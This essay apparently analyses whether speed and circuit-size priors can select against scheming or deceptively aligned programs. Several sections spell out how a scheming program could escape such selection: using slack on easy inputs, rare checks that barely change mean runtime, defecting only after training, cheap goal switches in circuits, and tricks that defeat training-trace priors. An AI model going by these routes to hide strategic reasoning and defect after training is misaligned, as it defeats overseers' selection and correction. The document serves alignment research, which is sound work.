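Proofs that a problem needs a certain amount of time often apply to only one kind of machine. In *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, Majumdar (2026) proves such a bound for a simple model of recursive programs, which has a finite set of states and a stack for storing symbols. No deterministic multitape Turing machine can decide in N^(2−ε) steps, for any positive ε, whether a program of size N can get from its starting state to a given final state with the stack empty at the start and finish.

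The proof turns a computation of T steps into a program whose size is about the square root of T. An algorithm much faster than N² could then find the output of any T-step computation in fewer than T steps, which contradicts the theorem that machines can solve more problems when given more time. The result doesn't cover computers that can jump to any memory address in one step.

### Problems with no fastest program

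Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that a task may have no fastest program, even on a fixed machine. His theory covers any measure of computing resources that has two properties, which Fortnow explains in *Favorite Theorems* (2005). The measure must give a value exactly when the program halts, and a computer must be able to check whether a program's value on an input equals a given number. Running time and memory use both have these properties.

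By Blum's speed-up theorem, for any computable amount of speed-up, there is a problem for which every program can be sped up by that much. For example, there is a problem such that whenever a program solves it in t(n) steps, another solves it in log t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. The second program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

The faster programs are also longer. *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups* (Helm and Young, 1971) proved that for some functions, the size needed for a much faster program grows more quickly than any computable function. For those functions, nobody can calculate in advance how many bits the next speed-up will take.

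Kt still has a best program for any finite set of outputs, because only finitely many programs are short enough to compete. But the best program may keep changing as the data grow. If a speed-up reduces a program's running time from 2^1000 steps to 1,000, the time term falls from 1,000 bits to about ten, enough to offset up to 990 bits of extra length. On Blum's problems, the savings on later inputs eventually exceed any fixed number of extra bits. Blum constructed these problems to have no fastest program, and ordinary training tasks may not resemble them. Still, anyone arguing about "the fastest program for the task" has to specify a finite set of inputs or show that a fastest program exists.

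Hutter's proof-searching method avoids Blum's theorem by considering only programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* shows that, among these programs, extra length gains very little speed in the long run. One program is within a fixed number of bits of the shortest and, on hard enough inputs, takes only about five times as long as the fastest, provided that the time limit is quick to compute. Under Kt, a factor of five in running time adds 2.3 bits.

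The drawback is the method's fixed delay. If the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, Hutter's bound on the delay is more than 10^302 steps, which adds about 1,000 bits under Kt. Leaving the proof out of the program therefore saves about as many bits as searching for it might add, much as in the blind search for a stored fact. Hutter notes that a program that runs repeatedly can store its progress, so the delay occurs only once.

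## Running time on training inputs and in the worst case

A program's running time usually depends on its input, so one program can be faster than another on some inputs and slower on others. Up to now, A and S have each taken a fixed number of steps per input, which hides this problem. If program p takes t(p, x) steps on input x, its "speed" can refer to three quantities:

- the training mean, which is the average of t(p, x) over the training distribution
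- the training maximum, which is the largest t(p, x) on any training input
- the overall maximum, which is the largest t(p, x) on any possible input

If the training set is finite, we can find p's mean and maximum running time on it by running p on every training input. The maximum over all possible inputs is infinite for any program that reads its whole input, unless we limit the input's length. Even with a limit of 1,000 bits, there are more than 10^301 inputs to try.

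Arguments about scheming don't always distinguish these quantities. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* defines speed by the number of steps on an average input, but its proposed cap on thinking time limits the maximum over training inputs. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* allows either the mean over a chosen distribution or the maximum over all inputs. Kt, S_Kt and S_Fast depend on the mean because they use total time, which for N training inputs is N times the mean.

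### Slack on easy inputs

Paul Colognese argues in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* that a limit on maximum running time lets a scheming program waste time on easy inputs. The hardest input determines the limit, so the program can use the leftover steps on easier inputs to plan its deception or check whether training has ended. A limit on the mean would count every wasted step, on any input.

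Suppose half the training inputs need 1,000,000 steps and half need 200,000. An honest program then has a mean running time of 600,000 steps and a maximum of 1,000,000. A scheming program that takes 200,000 extra steps on each easy input has a mean of 700,000 and the same maximum. It could take up to 800,000 extra steps on each easy input without raising the maximum.

Under Kt, the rise in mean running time adds only about 0.22 bits. The table shows how the result changes if the 200,000 extra steps occur on other inputs.

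| Inputs with extra steps | Mean | Maximum | Bits added by log of mean | Bits added by log of maximum | Bits added per input if logs are summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 700,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hard half | 700,000 | 1,200,000 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| All | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

A prior that sums the logarithm of running time over all inputs penalizes wasted steps most when they fall on the easy half, because they double the running time there. The penalty would cancel a 40-bit advantage in length after about 80 inputs, compared with about 300 if the wasted steps fell on the hard half.

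A program without memory can't easily use the spare time it has on easy inputs. On a hard input, it has no time to reason from its own goal to good behaviour, so something else has to make it do the task, such as a stored copy of the intended goal, and that makes the program longer. A program with memory can do this reasoning on an easy input, store the conclusion, and look it up on a hard one.

Colognese proposes selecting for a low mean running time by limiting the mean and gradually raising the limit until some program performs well, much like the rising cap on thinking time. In a more practical version, a second model predicts how much thinking each task needs, and the program gets only that much. This leaves no spare time if the predictions are right. But a program that is already deceptive could exaggerate how much time it needs, so Colognese suggests training the predictor separately.

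### Checks that run on only a few inputs

A mean has the opposite weakness, because a long computation on a few inputs can barely change it. A routine that takes C steps and runs on a fraction q of the inputs adds q × C steps to the mean. A 200,000-step check that runs on one input in a thousand adds 200 steps to a mean of 600,000, which raises Kt by about 0.0005 bits. A billion-step check that runs on one input in a million adds 1,000 steps, or 0.0024 bits.

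A program with a low mean could therefore still do a lot of strategic reasoning on a few inputs, and one of those might be enough for it to do irreversible harm. A limit on the training maximum would rule out the billion-step check if it ran on any training input. But the maximum depends only on the most demanding inputs, so a 200,000-step check that runs rarely, and only on easy inputs, leaves it unchanged and hardly affects the mean.

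A linear penalty on mean running time doesn't solve this. If S spends its 200,000 extra steps on only one input in a thousand, the penalty needed to offset its 40-bit lead rises from 0.0002 to 0.2 bits per step. At that rate, the honest program's penalty for its 600,000 steps is 120,000 bits.

Checking rarely can also make the program miss opportunities or act late. A program without memory that checks one input in a thousand can defect only on those inputs, so it would almost certainly miss an opportunity that lasted for a single input. Carlsmith notes that if a scheming model waits too long, people have more time to learn how to control such models, and the model may help them by doing its work well. However, if training ends permanently, checking one input in a thousand delays defection by only about a thousand inputs on average.

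Every training input requires good behaviour, even if the program rarely runs the check. Unless the program has stored its decision to comply, it must therefore repeat the reasoning behind that decision on every training input. On Carlsmith's estimate, this reasoning takes 0.1 percent of the computation, or 600 steps out of 600,000. That is three times the average of 200 steps per input that the 200,000-step check adds when it runs on one input in a thousand.

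### Estimating a mean from samples

If training draws its inputs from a distribution, we can only estimate the mean running time from a sample, which can easily miss rare checks. If a check runs on one input in a million, a sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 90 percent chance of including none that trigger it.

*LeapsAndBounds* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2018), which studies how to find the settings that make a program run fastest on average, gives an extreme case. Suppose a program takes b steps with probability 1/b and no time otherwise. Its mean running time is 1 step for any b, but someone who doesn't know b can't estimate that mean without seeing at least one slow run. That takes on the order of b steps, and b could be any size.

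Their remedy is to stop runs at a time limit that at most a small fraction δ of inputs exceed, and to count each stopped run as taking exactly that long. Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues (2019), in *Procrastinating with Confidence*, say how much testing this requires. To establish that a program's mean exceeds the best one by a factor of more than 1 + ε, even with such a limit, it is enough to run the program for on the order of

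(best mean) / (ε² × δ)

steps, and in the worst case this much may be necessary. If the best mean is 600,000 steps and δ is one percent, detecting a 10 percent difference takes about 6 billion steps, leaving out constants. Detecting a 0.1 percent difference takes 10,000 times as many. Comparing two particular programs can be much easier. If S takes 0.1 percent longer than A on every input, running both on the same input reveals the difference at once.

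The time limit makes the mean measurable by not counting time beyond the limit, even on inputs where a program might hide its reasoning. If δ is one percent, a program could run for any length of time on one input in a hundred, and each of those runs would count only as much as the limit. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a newer approach that replaces the mean with a utility function, which assigns each running time a value between 0 and 1. It has a similar drawback, because unlimited reasoning on a fraction q of the inputs can lower the average utility by at most q.

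### Computation that happens only after training

During training, a scheming program has to check its situation and decide to comply. After training, it may plan and carry out whatever it was waiting to do. No measure based on training inputs includes this later computation. If S takes 10^15 steps on the first input after training, its mean and maximum running times on the training inputs stay the same. Its weight under S_Kt and S_Fast doesn't change either, because the only running time that affects it is the time S takes to print the training outputs.

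Description length includes code that runs only after training, and circuit size includes gates that training never uses. Both measures therefore penalize a program with a separate routine for defecting. But S doesn't need one, because the planner that decides to comply during training can decide to defect afterwards. A contains the same planner, so the planner doesn't make S longer or larger than A.

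The overall maximum would include what S does after training, but no algorithm can compute it in general. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) shows that if T(n) is always at least n + 1, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary multi-tape Turing machine takes at most T(n) steps on every input, where n is the input's length.

The proof takes any program H that needs no input and builds a machine around it. Given an input of n symbols, the machine works like this:

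1. Simulate H for n + 1 steps, using the input only to count them.
2. If H is still running, stop.
3. If H has already halted, loop forever.

If H never halts, the machine takes n + 1 steps on every input. If H halts, the machine runs forever on all sufficiently long inputs. An algorithm that could verify the limit would therefore determine whether H halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

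If H halts after a billion steps, the machine is fast on every input shorter than a billion symbols. Testing it on ordinary inputs would reveal nothing unusual, and the same might be true of testing a scheming program on training inputs. The machine's behaviour depends only on the length of its input, whereas a scheming program could respond to any sign that training has ended.

Gajser also identifies time limits that an algorithm can verify. If the limit is so tight that, for some input length, the machine can't read its whole input, checking a finite number of runs is enough. For one-tape machines, an algorithm can also verify suitable limits that grow more slowly than n log n. But machines that fast can recognise only regular languages, so they are too weak for open-ended planning.

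Neural networks that run repeatedly on their own output have the same problem. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that such networks can imitate any Turing machine even at a width of four. If their running time is unlimited, therefore, no algorithm can decide in general whether some input will ever lead them to a particular result.

### Bounds that hold on every input

Engineers need worst-case bounds for systems in which a late answer counts as a failure. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, describe two ways to look for them. Engineers in industry commonly time the program on a selection of inputs, but the longest observed run generally underestimates the true maximum. The other method analyses the code without running it and calculates an upper bound for every path through the program. This bound would cover a path that S takes only after training,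 even if nobody knew which input led there.

The second method works because engineers write these programs in a restricted form, with known limits on loops and recursion. A planner that searches until it finds a good enough plan may have no such limit. The bound can also be far above the true maximum, because the analysis may include paths that no input can trigger. Using this bound could then penalise A for computation that A never does.

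We could instead bound the running time with a timer that stops the program after 1,000,000 steps on any input. This would also restrict S after training, although S could spread a longer plan over many inputs if it had memory. But the timer would affect the choice between A and S only if S needed more than 1,000,000 steps on some training input.

Even if we could compute the overall maximum, it might not favour A. Both programs contain a general planner, and some unusual input could give either planner an enormous problem. If A takes 10^15 steps on its worst possible input, S can use that many steps to defect without exceeding A's maximum. The slack problem therefore also arises when the maximum is taken over all possible inputs instead of the training set.

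### Averaging over every describable input

Another option is to keep the mean but choose a distribution that gives some weight to every input. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* presents a theorem by Levin, Li and Vitányi about a distribution based on the weights 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. If a polynomial-time algorithm solves a decidable problem with an error probability of at most 1/n³ on n-bit inputs drawn from this distribution, then some polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem correctly on every input.

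The proof uses the fact that "the first n-bit input on which this algorithm fails" is a short description of an input. That input's probability is therefore more than 1/n³ once n is large enough. If the algorithm's error probability stays below 1/n³, it can fail on inputs of only finitely many lengths, and a correct algorithm can store the answers for those inputs.

A mean under such a distribution could include what S does after training. Suppose S defects on an input that takes 30 bits to describe, and then runs for 10^15 steps. This input has a probability of about 2^(−30), so it adds about 930,000 steps to the mean, more than the 600,000 from everything else. But under Kt, the increase is only about 1.4 bits. If the input took 100 bits to describe, as a realistic one easily might, its contribution would be negligible. We also can't calculate the probabilities, because K is incomputable.

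### Machinery that training never uses

The 2022 post *Training Trace Priors* suggests penalising a circuit for parts that training never tests, because a hidden routine for defecting would be such a part. The method records the output of every gate on each training input. In the simplest case, the decision to defect is a gate that outputs 0 throughout training and 1 afterwards.

The post's first version favours gates that output 0 and 1 equally often. This would discourage useful specialisation, such as having a separate part of the circuit recognise dogs when most training pictures show cats. The revised version penalises a gate only if it outputs either 0 or 1 fewer than q times in N runs. If q is ten and N is a million, the dog recogniser avoids the penalty as long as each of its gates outputs both 0 and 1 at least ten times during training.

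Readers of the post found ways around both versions. One described a circuit with two mirrored halves, in which a random choice determines which half does the computation. Every gate then outputs 1 half the time, whatever the circuit computes. A size penalty would discourage this because it doubles the circuit's size, but the post's author worried about methods that add fewer gates. If the circuit interprets a program written in its own internal language, different gates can perform the check for the end of training each time, depending on how long earlier loops ran. The author thought this might take only a few extra gates, and estimated that such priors provide only a few bits of pressure against deception.

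A follow-up, *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, notes that the penalty allows very deep circuits, so it wouldn't discourage S from reasoning for a long time on training inputs. Another reader of the original post doubted that deception needs parts that go unused in training. A model that has learned to add single-digit numbers may apply the same algorithm to 10 + 2 without activating any new part. S could defect in the same way, because its planner runs on every training input and reaches a different conclusion only when the situation changes.

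## Circuit size and circuit depth

A logic circuit does the same amount of work on every input, so we don't have to choose between mean and maximum running time when we measure it. It has no loops, and every gate produces an output even if the final answer doesn't depend on that gate. We can count the gates and trace the longest path without running the circuit on any data.

A circuit works for only one input length. A program can add numbers of any length, but a circuit for 64-bit numbers can't add 65-bit ones. Solving a problem for every length takes a family of circuits, one per length, and the members need not resemble each other. A family can solve problems that no program can. For instance, the circuit for n-bit inputs could output 1 whatever the input if the n-th program halts, and 0 if it doesn't. Each circuit in this family is trivial, but no algorithm can determine which circuits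 belong to it. A prior over circuits therefore makes sense only for a fixed input length and gives no guidance about longer inputs.

### From steps to gates

If a program can run a loop up to a thousand times, the circuit that replaces it contains a thousand copies of the loop. The most direct way to turn a Turing machine into a circuit is to use a small block of gates for each tape square at each step. The block computes the square's new contents from its old contents and those of its two neighbours, which is enough because the head moves only one square at a time. A run of T steps can reach about T squares, so this construction uses on the order of T² gates.

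Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer reduced the gate count to the order of T log T in 1979. Few squares change in any one step, but the direct construction needs gates for all of them because the head's position depends on the input. Pippenger and Fischer first rearrange the machine so that its head follows the same route on every input of a given length. This slows the machine by a factor of order log T, but each step then needs only one block of gates. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the circuit needs 20 million gates instead of a trillion.

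T must be the largest number of steps the program takes on any input of that length, so circuits built this way leave the same slack on easy inputs as a limit on maximum running time. A circuit that reproduces S on every input also needs gates for whatever S does after training, which a limit on training inputs doesn't count.

Even if we ignore what happens after training, A's 1,000,000 steps per input become about 19.9 million gates and S's 1,200,000 become about 24.2 million. S's program is 40 bits shorter, but a program enters its circuit only as constants on the tape, so S's circuit has about 40 fewer constants and 4.3 million more gates. These figures are for circuits we know how to build, and either program might have a much smaller one.

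### How many gates a function needs

Claude Shannon used a counting argument in 1949 to show that most functions need enormous circuits. A function that turns n bits into one bit can be written as a table of 2^n zeros and ones, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. For n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 entries, which gives 2^1,048,576 functions.

There are far fewer circuits with 40,000 gates than there are functions of 20 bits. Specifying each gate takes 4 bits to choose one of the 16 possible operations on two bits, and about 30.6 bits to choose its two inputs. This counts each circuit many times, because renumbering the gates doesn't change the circuit. Correcting for that reduces the total to about 20.7 bits per gate, so there are fewer than 2^830,000 circuits. At most one function in 2^218,000 has a circuit that small. In general, almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, or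 52,000 for n = 20, and Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that slightly more than this is enough for every function.

The argument doesn't identify a particular function that needs so many gates, and the lower bounds proved for specific functions have been very weak. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) proves that 3-SAT needs at least about 2.4 gates per input bit, and a 2022 result gives 3.1 per bit for certain other functions. The first bound that grows faster than the input appeared on November 24, 2026, in an OpenAI paper about matrix multiplication. An internal AI model wrote the paper, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed the bound only after OpenAI had posted it.

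The bound concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list differ. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies a computer-checked translation of the paper's result into ordinary circuits. Take a list of 2^w words with 2w bits each, and let N be the total number of bits. For some positive constant η and all sufficiently large w, any circuit that solves the problem needs more than

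(N × w^η − 3N) / 4

gates. Since w is roughly log₂ N, this grows slightly faster than N. The proof gives no value for η.

For an ordinary task, we can count the gates in a circuit we have, but we can almost never prove that it is close to the smallest possible. If someone found strategic reasoning in a 10,000-gate circuit, nobody could show that the smallest circuit for the task lacks it unless they found a smaller circuit without it.

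### Small circuits and shallow circuits

A small circuit can still be deep. In ordinary addition, a carry may have to pass through every position, so the depth grows in proportion to the length of the numbers. A faster adder first works out whether each position creates a carry, passes one on or absorbs it. It then combines these results for neighbouring positions in pairs, then combines the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes six rounds for 64-bit numbers, and the depth grows only with the logarithm of the length.

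Every function has a fairly shallow circuit if we don't limit the circuit's size. The circuit can contain the function's whole lookup table and use each input bit to discard half of the remaining entries, which takes about two layers of gates per bit. For a 50-bit input, the depth is about 100, but the table has 2^50 entries, or about a quadrillion.

No one knows whether small circuits can always be made shallow without becoming huge. Problems in the class P have polynomial-time algorithms, so by Pippenger and Fischer's theorem they have circuits of polynomial size. The class NC contains the problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and depth at most some fixed power of log n. Most theorists expect some problems in P to lie outside NC. The standard candidate is evaluating a given circuit on a given input, because if that problem were in NC, all of P would be.

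This question appears to be still open in December 2026. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it has been answered for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. An algebraic circuit of polynomial size that computes a polynomial of polynomial degree can be converted to one with a depth of order (log n)². Anthropic's November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that the permanent, a polynomial, has no algebraic circuit of polynomial size.

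According to Fortnow, that proof does not establish the corresponding claim about Boolean circuits, that circuits of polynomial size and depth of order (log n)² cannot count the solutions to NP problems. This claim would follow from a proof that some function in P has no shallow circuits of polynomial size, since the counting problems include every function in P. So no such proof was known either.

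Theorists had made little progress even on circuits of logarithmic depth. In September 2026, *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* still described proving superlinear lower bounds on the size of these circuits as an open problem. The element distinctness bound holds at any depth, so it applies to these circuits too.

It is an open question whether the strategic reasoning involved in scheming can run in parallel. If this reasoning consists of simulating other agents step by step, it resembles circuit evaluation, and it may be impossible to do with a shallow circuit of reasonable size. Nobody has proved that it is impossible, so a preference for shallow circuits doesn't provably exclude any kind of reasoning that a small circuit can do.

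### The description hidden in the gate count

We can describe a circuit by numbering its s gates and listing each gate's operation and the two gates that feed it. Picking one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, so the wiring takes about 2 log₂ s bits per gate. For 10,000 gates, that is 26.6 bits per gate, or about 266,000 bits in all. Specifying the operation adds at most four bits per gate.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger claims that circuit size, unlike running time on Turing machines, can define a prior on its own, because a gate count is already a kind of description length. Padding a circuit adds gates, and for a fixed number of input bits, only finitely many circuits have any given size.

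The weights still have to fall quickly. The number of circuits with s gates grows roughly like s^s, even if we count renumbered copies only once. Suppose each extra gate divided a circuit's weight by the same factor 2^c. The circuits with s gates would then have a total weight of about

2^(s log₂ s − cs)

which grows without limit once log₂ s exceeds c. So no fixed penalty per gate works, however large. The weight of a circuit must fall somewhat faster than s^(−s). A weight of s^(−2s), which is 2 to the power of minus the wiring bits, is enough. At 10,000 gates, one more gate then costs about 29.5 bits: 26.6 for its own wiring, and the rest because every other address gets slightly longer.

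Giving weight only to the smallest circuit for each function would keep the total weight finite even without this steep fall, because there are finitely many functions of 20 input bits. But if each gate only halved the weight, nearly all of it would go to functions that need about 50,000 gates, because they far outnumber the simpler ones. Their tables look random, so a learner with this prior would give each unseen answer a probability of about one half, however much data it had seen.

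Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* says that circuit size leaves no balance between speed and simplicity to tune. That is right if training simply picks the smallest circuit. If training behaves more like a random draw, someone still has to decide how steeply probability falls as circuits get larger, and the number of possible circuits of each size sets only a minimum steepness. The set of allowed gates also matters. An XOR, which checks whether two bits differ, takes one gate if all 16 two-input operations are available and four if the only gate is NAND, so changing the gate set can reverse the ranking of two circuits.

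Limiting a circuit's depth barely limits its description length. A circuit of depth 50 with one output can have up to 2^50 − 1 gates, so a prior based on depth would need weights that fall doubly exponentially with depth to keep their sum finite. Even a prior that steep would barely distinguish a circuit with a thousand gates from one of the same depth with a quadrillion.

### A strategic module beside the task

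Suppose a circuit of 10,000 gates and depth 50 performs a task, and we add a strategic module of 2,000 gates and depth 30 that reads the same inputs and runs in parallel with the rest. The module increases the circuit's size by 20% but need not increase its depth.

| Measure | Task circuit | With module | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 gates | 12,000 gates | 20 percent |
| Depth | 50 | 50 | none |
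| Wiring description | 266,000 bits | 325,000 bits | about 59,000 bits |
| Time term in Kt, at one step per gate | 13.29 bits | 13.55 bits | 0.26 bits |

About 54,000 of the 59,000 bits describe the module's own wiring. The rest come from the original gates, whose addresses are longer when there are 12,000 gates to choose from. If we treat circuits that differ only in their numbering as the same, the increase drops to about 33,000 bits. Both figures are far larger than the 40 bits that S saves in the running example, or the maximum of 50 that Carlsmith allows.

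Kt would also count the length of the module written as a program, which could be small because a short loop might generate all 2,000 gates. A circuit has to contain every repetition of the loop, so its description grows with the amount of computation as well as with the number of different instructions.

The effect on depth depends on when the task needs the module's conclusion. Here the module takes 30 layers, so it causes no delay if the task first uses the conclusion after layer 30. If the task needed the conclusion after layer 20, the longest path would be the module's 30 layers plus the task's remaining 30, or 60. If the circuit had to decide whether to cooperate before starting the task, the depth would be 80.

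A circuit can avoid most of that delay by computing an honest answer and a treacherous answer in parallel, then using the module's conclusion to select one. Selecting takes two layers, so if both answers are ready by layer 50, the total depth is 52. But the gates for the treacherous answer add to the circuit's size.

A penalty on circuit size therefore applies to every module, whether or not it is used. A 2,000-gate routine that never changes an output during training adds the same 59,000 bits as one that is active on every input. A penalty on depth applies only to computation that lengthens the longest path through the circuit. A learner that selected for low depth alone could end up with a huge amount of scheming computation running in parallel.

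### When the module shares gates

The 59,000-bit figure holds only if the module shares no gates with the circuit that does the task. If the task requires planning, much of the module may already be in that circuit. If 1,900 of the module's 2,000 gates are already there, the scheming circuit has 10,100 gates, and its wiring description is only about 2,900 bits longer than the honest circuit's.

However, components are harder to share in a circuit than in a program. A program can call one planner twice, first to decide whether to cooperate and then to do the task, without getting much longer. Each gate in a circuit computes only once per input, so the circuit needs two copies of the planner unless a single round of planning serves both purposes.

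A circuit can switch its planner from the intended goal to another one after training without needing a second planner. Suppose the planner receives its goal as a 50-bit address, and some part of the circuit signals whether training has ended. The wires on which the two goals' addresses agree stay constant, and each of the others carries either the signal or its opposite. The switch needs at most one NOT gate in addition to the test for the end of training.

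If that test uses ten gates, the whole addition takes about 300 bits. This circuit resembles the fast deceptive program, which stores both goals and checks whether training is over. The honest circuit is still smaller because it doesn't need the test. The gap may be even larger, because a planner with a fixed goal has gates with constant inputs, which we can remove.

S differs because it stores only its own goal and works out the trainers' goal on each input. A simpler goal has a shorter address, which saves bits in a program but very few gates in a circuit, where the address consists of constants that take few gates or none. Working out the trainers' goal takes extra gates unless the task already requires all of that reasoning.

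This argument also assumes that the 10,000-gate circuit already contains the intended goal. In Carlsmith's picture, the model already represents what the trainers want, so the honest circuit needs only a pointer to that concept, which takes far fewer than 2,000 additional gates. If the model lacks the concept, writing the goal into the circuit could take more than 2,000 additional gates, and the scheming circuit would then be smaller.

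### Smallest circuits and fastest programs

As Christiano has pointed out, the smallest circuit for a task isn't quite the same as the fastest program, though forum discussions often treat it as if it were. A program can adapt its computation to the input, so it can store a big table and look at only the entry it needs. A circuit has to contain gates for the whole table, and all of them count toward its size. Christiano regards circuit size as another, relatively extreme way of trading complexity against speed.

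Running time and circuit size can differ greatly, as with a lookup table of 2^20 random bits. On a computer that can jump to any memory address, a program reads the 20-bit input and fetches the answer in a few dozen steps, so a penalty on running time alone would hardly affect it. A circuit for the same table needs about 52,000 gates. At roughly 20 bits per gate, it takes about a million bits to describe, as many as the program has to store. So for random data, circuit size measures much the same thing as program length.

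For a short program that runs for a long time, circuit size mostly reflects running time. With Pippenger and Fischer's construction, each step A takes beyond its first million adds about 21 gates, or about 1,100 bits of wiring. Under a linear penalty, A overtakes S at 0.0002 bits per step, so the construction's penalty per step is more than five million times what is needed. The true figure could be much lower if A has a smaller circuit.

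One reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* found it nonstandard to call circuit size a speed prior and contrast it with simplicity. The arithmetic supports this objection, because a small circuit must both store little information and do little computation, whereas under Kt an enormous amount of computation adds only a few bits.

The steepness also determines when a circuit memorizes answers instead of computing them. A table of answers with one output bit takes fewer gates than A's 19.9 million for inputs of at most 29 bits. At 100 bits the table would need about 10^28 gates, far more than a circuit that runs the algorithm. A circuit for an exponential-time search can be as large as a table of the answers, so the smallest circuit for such a problem might store the search's results instead of running the search.

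Christiano mentions measures that depend even more on speed than circuit size does, such as query complexity, which counts only how many bits of the input a procedure reads. Stored information and reasoning don't add to that count, so penalizing it would discourage scheming only if scheming meant reading more of the input.

### Charging for wires

Another reader of Hubinger's post suggested a family of "realizable-speed" priors. To define one, we pick a model of physics, such as three-dimensional space, and treat the algorithm that would finish soonest under that model as the most probable. In one version, each gate takes a fixed amount of space and time, each wire takes space and time in proportion to its length, and no two parts may overlap.

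The proposal addresses a flaw in circuit depth, which ignores the time signals take to travel along wires. A table with 2^50 entries has a depth of only about 100, but its entries take up space. The volume a signal can reach within time t grows like t³, so reaching the farthest entry takes time of order 2^(50/3), or about 100,000. If the circuit must also shed heat through its surface, the number of gates within reach grows only like t², and the time rises to 2^25, or about 34 million. Giant tables are therefore slow despite their low depth.

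A reply described the realizable-speed prior as basically a circuit size prior and asked how the two differed. The proposer answered that circuit size ignores congestion, the difficulty of fitting all the wires in. A size prior prefers one tangled circuit of N − 1 gates to two separate circuits of N/2 gates each, while a realizable-speed prior tends to prefer the separate circuits because their wires are shorter. A size prior also prefers the smaller of two circuits even if it is ten times as deep and saves only one gate. The proposer suspected that penalizing wires would favour designs that break problems into parts, but hadn't tested this.

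The strategic module would no longer go unpenalized under such a prior. Adding 2,000 gates to 10,000 increases the volume by 20 percent. If the module sits in the middle and pushes everything else outwards, distances and wire delays grow by about 6 percent. If it sits at the edge and its result isn't urgent, the task may not slow down. A physical speed prior thus narrows the gap between size and depth, but its penalty for the module is closer to Kt's fraction of a bit than to 59,000 bits, unless the penalty for delay is very steep.

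### Can a circuit prior rule out deception?

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger left open the possibility that circuit size was the right prior for preventing deception. Nothing showed that it balanced speed and simplicity correctly, but Hubinger had no strong reason to think that it didn't. By 2024 Hubinger had changed position, writing in a forum discussion about counting arguments for scheming that circuit priors had once seemed as if they might work, but that they don't get rid of deceptive alignment. Finding any prior that reasonably rules out deception seemed infeasible to Hubinger, who had become more hopeful about evidence from experiments.

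Hubinger didn't give the reasons for the change there, but the module example shows one weakness in the case for circuit size. It compares a scheming circuit with the same circuit with the scheming removed, so the second circuit is smaller by construction. If the same planning performs the task and produces the scheming, there may be no separate module to remove. The example also leaves out circuits that search for an algorithm while they run, which are central to Hubinger's argument that even the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive.

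## Why the speed penalty cannot simply be turned up

Kt leaves S almost 40 bits ahead of A, and a harsher penalty on running time would reverse that. But other programs also fit the training data and run much faster than A, while giving wrong answers, or none, on new inputs. As the penalty gets harsher, more of them rank ahead of A.

### Tables, unrolled loops and bouncing spheres

The lookup table is the extreme case. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs of 50 bits, each with a 50-bit answer. A plain table takes 100 bits per entry, or a million bits in all. If the entries are sorted, a computer that can jump to any memory address finds the right one in about 14 comparisons and answers in fewer than 1,000 steps, compared with A's 1,000,000. The table has no answer for any other input.

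If A is 100,000 bits long, the table is 900,000 bits longer. Under Kt, a thousandfold gain in speed offsets only about ten of those bits, so A still ranks far above the table. Under a linear penalty on mean running time, the table overtakes A at about 0.9 bits per step, far above the 0.0002 at which A overtakes S. If S and the table were A's only rivals, A would rank first under any linear penalty between those two values.

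A table isn't always the fastest program. One reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* pointed out that if the answer is just the last bit of the input, a circuit can output that bit at once, while a table needs several layers of gates. The reply was that realistic tasks are hardly ever that easy. In the comments on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, another reader argued that a pure speed prior selects a search tree containing only the training data. The post's author agreed about the extreme case but defended moderate penalties. With limited time, a Go player does better with good rules of thumb than with abstract reasoning, even though rules of thumb are a step towards a table.

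*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a survey of these arguments, states the hope behind speed priors as a conjecture: if a set of tasks doesn't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given performance on them is not deceptive. If speed means running time, the conjecture could be true but useless, because the fastest program could be a lookup table. A lookup table can't scheme because it does no planning, but it also can't handle inputs it doesn't already contain.

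Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives unrolled loops as another example. A loop tests after each pass whether to continue. A program can avoid those tests by containing a separate copy of the loop's code for each pass, but then it fails on any input that needs more passes than there are copies. Suppose the loop's code takes 100 bits, no training input needs more than 50 passes, and each test takes two steps. Unrolling adds 4,900 bits and saves at most 100 steps, so a speed penalty favors it only above 49 bits per step. Loops in circuits are always unrolled, and the smallest circuit that fits the data tends to contain only as many copies of a loop as the hardest training input needs. A preference for small circuits can therefore cause this failure even if no one set the speed penalty too high.

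Hubinger's main example is a box of bouncing spheres. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions, because a rule about which pairs to skip takes extra code. A program that checks only neighbours is faster and does just as well in training, but goes wrong once the spheres mix.

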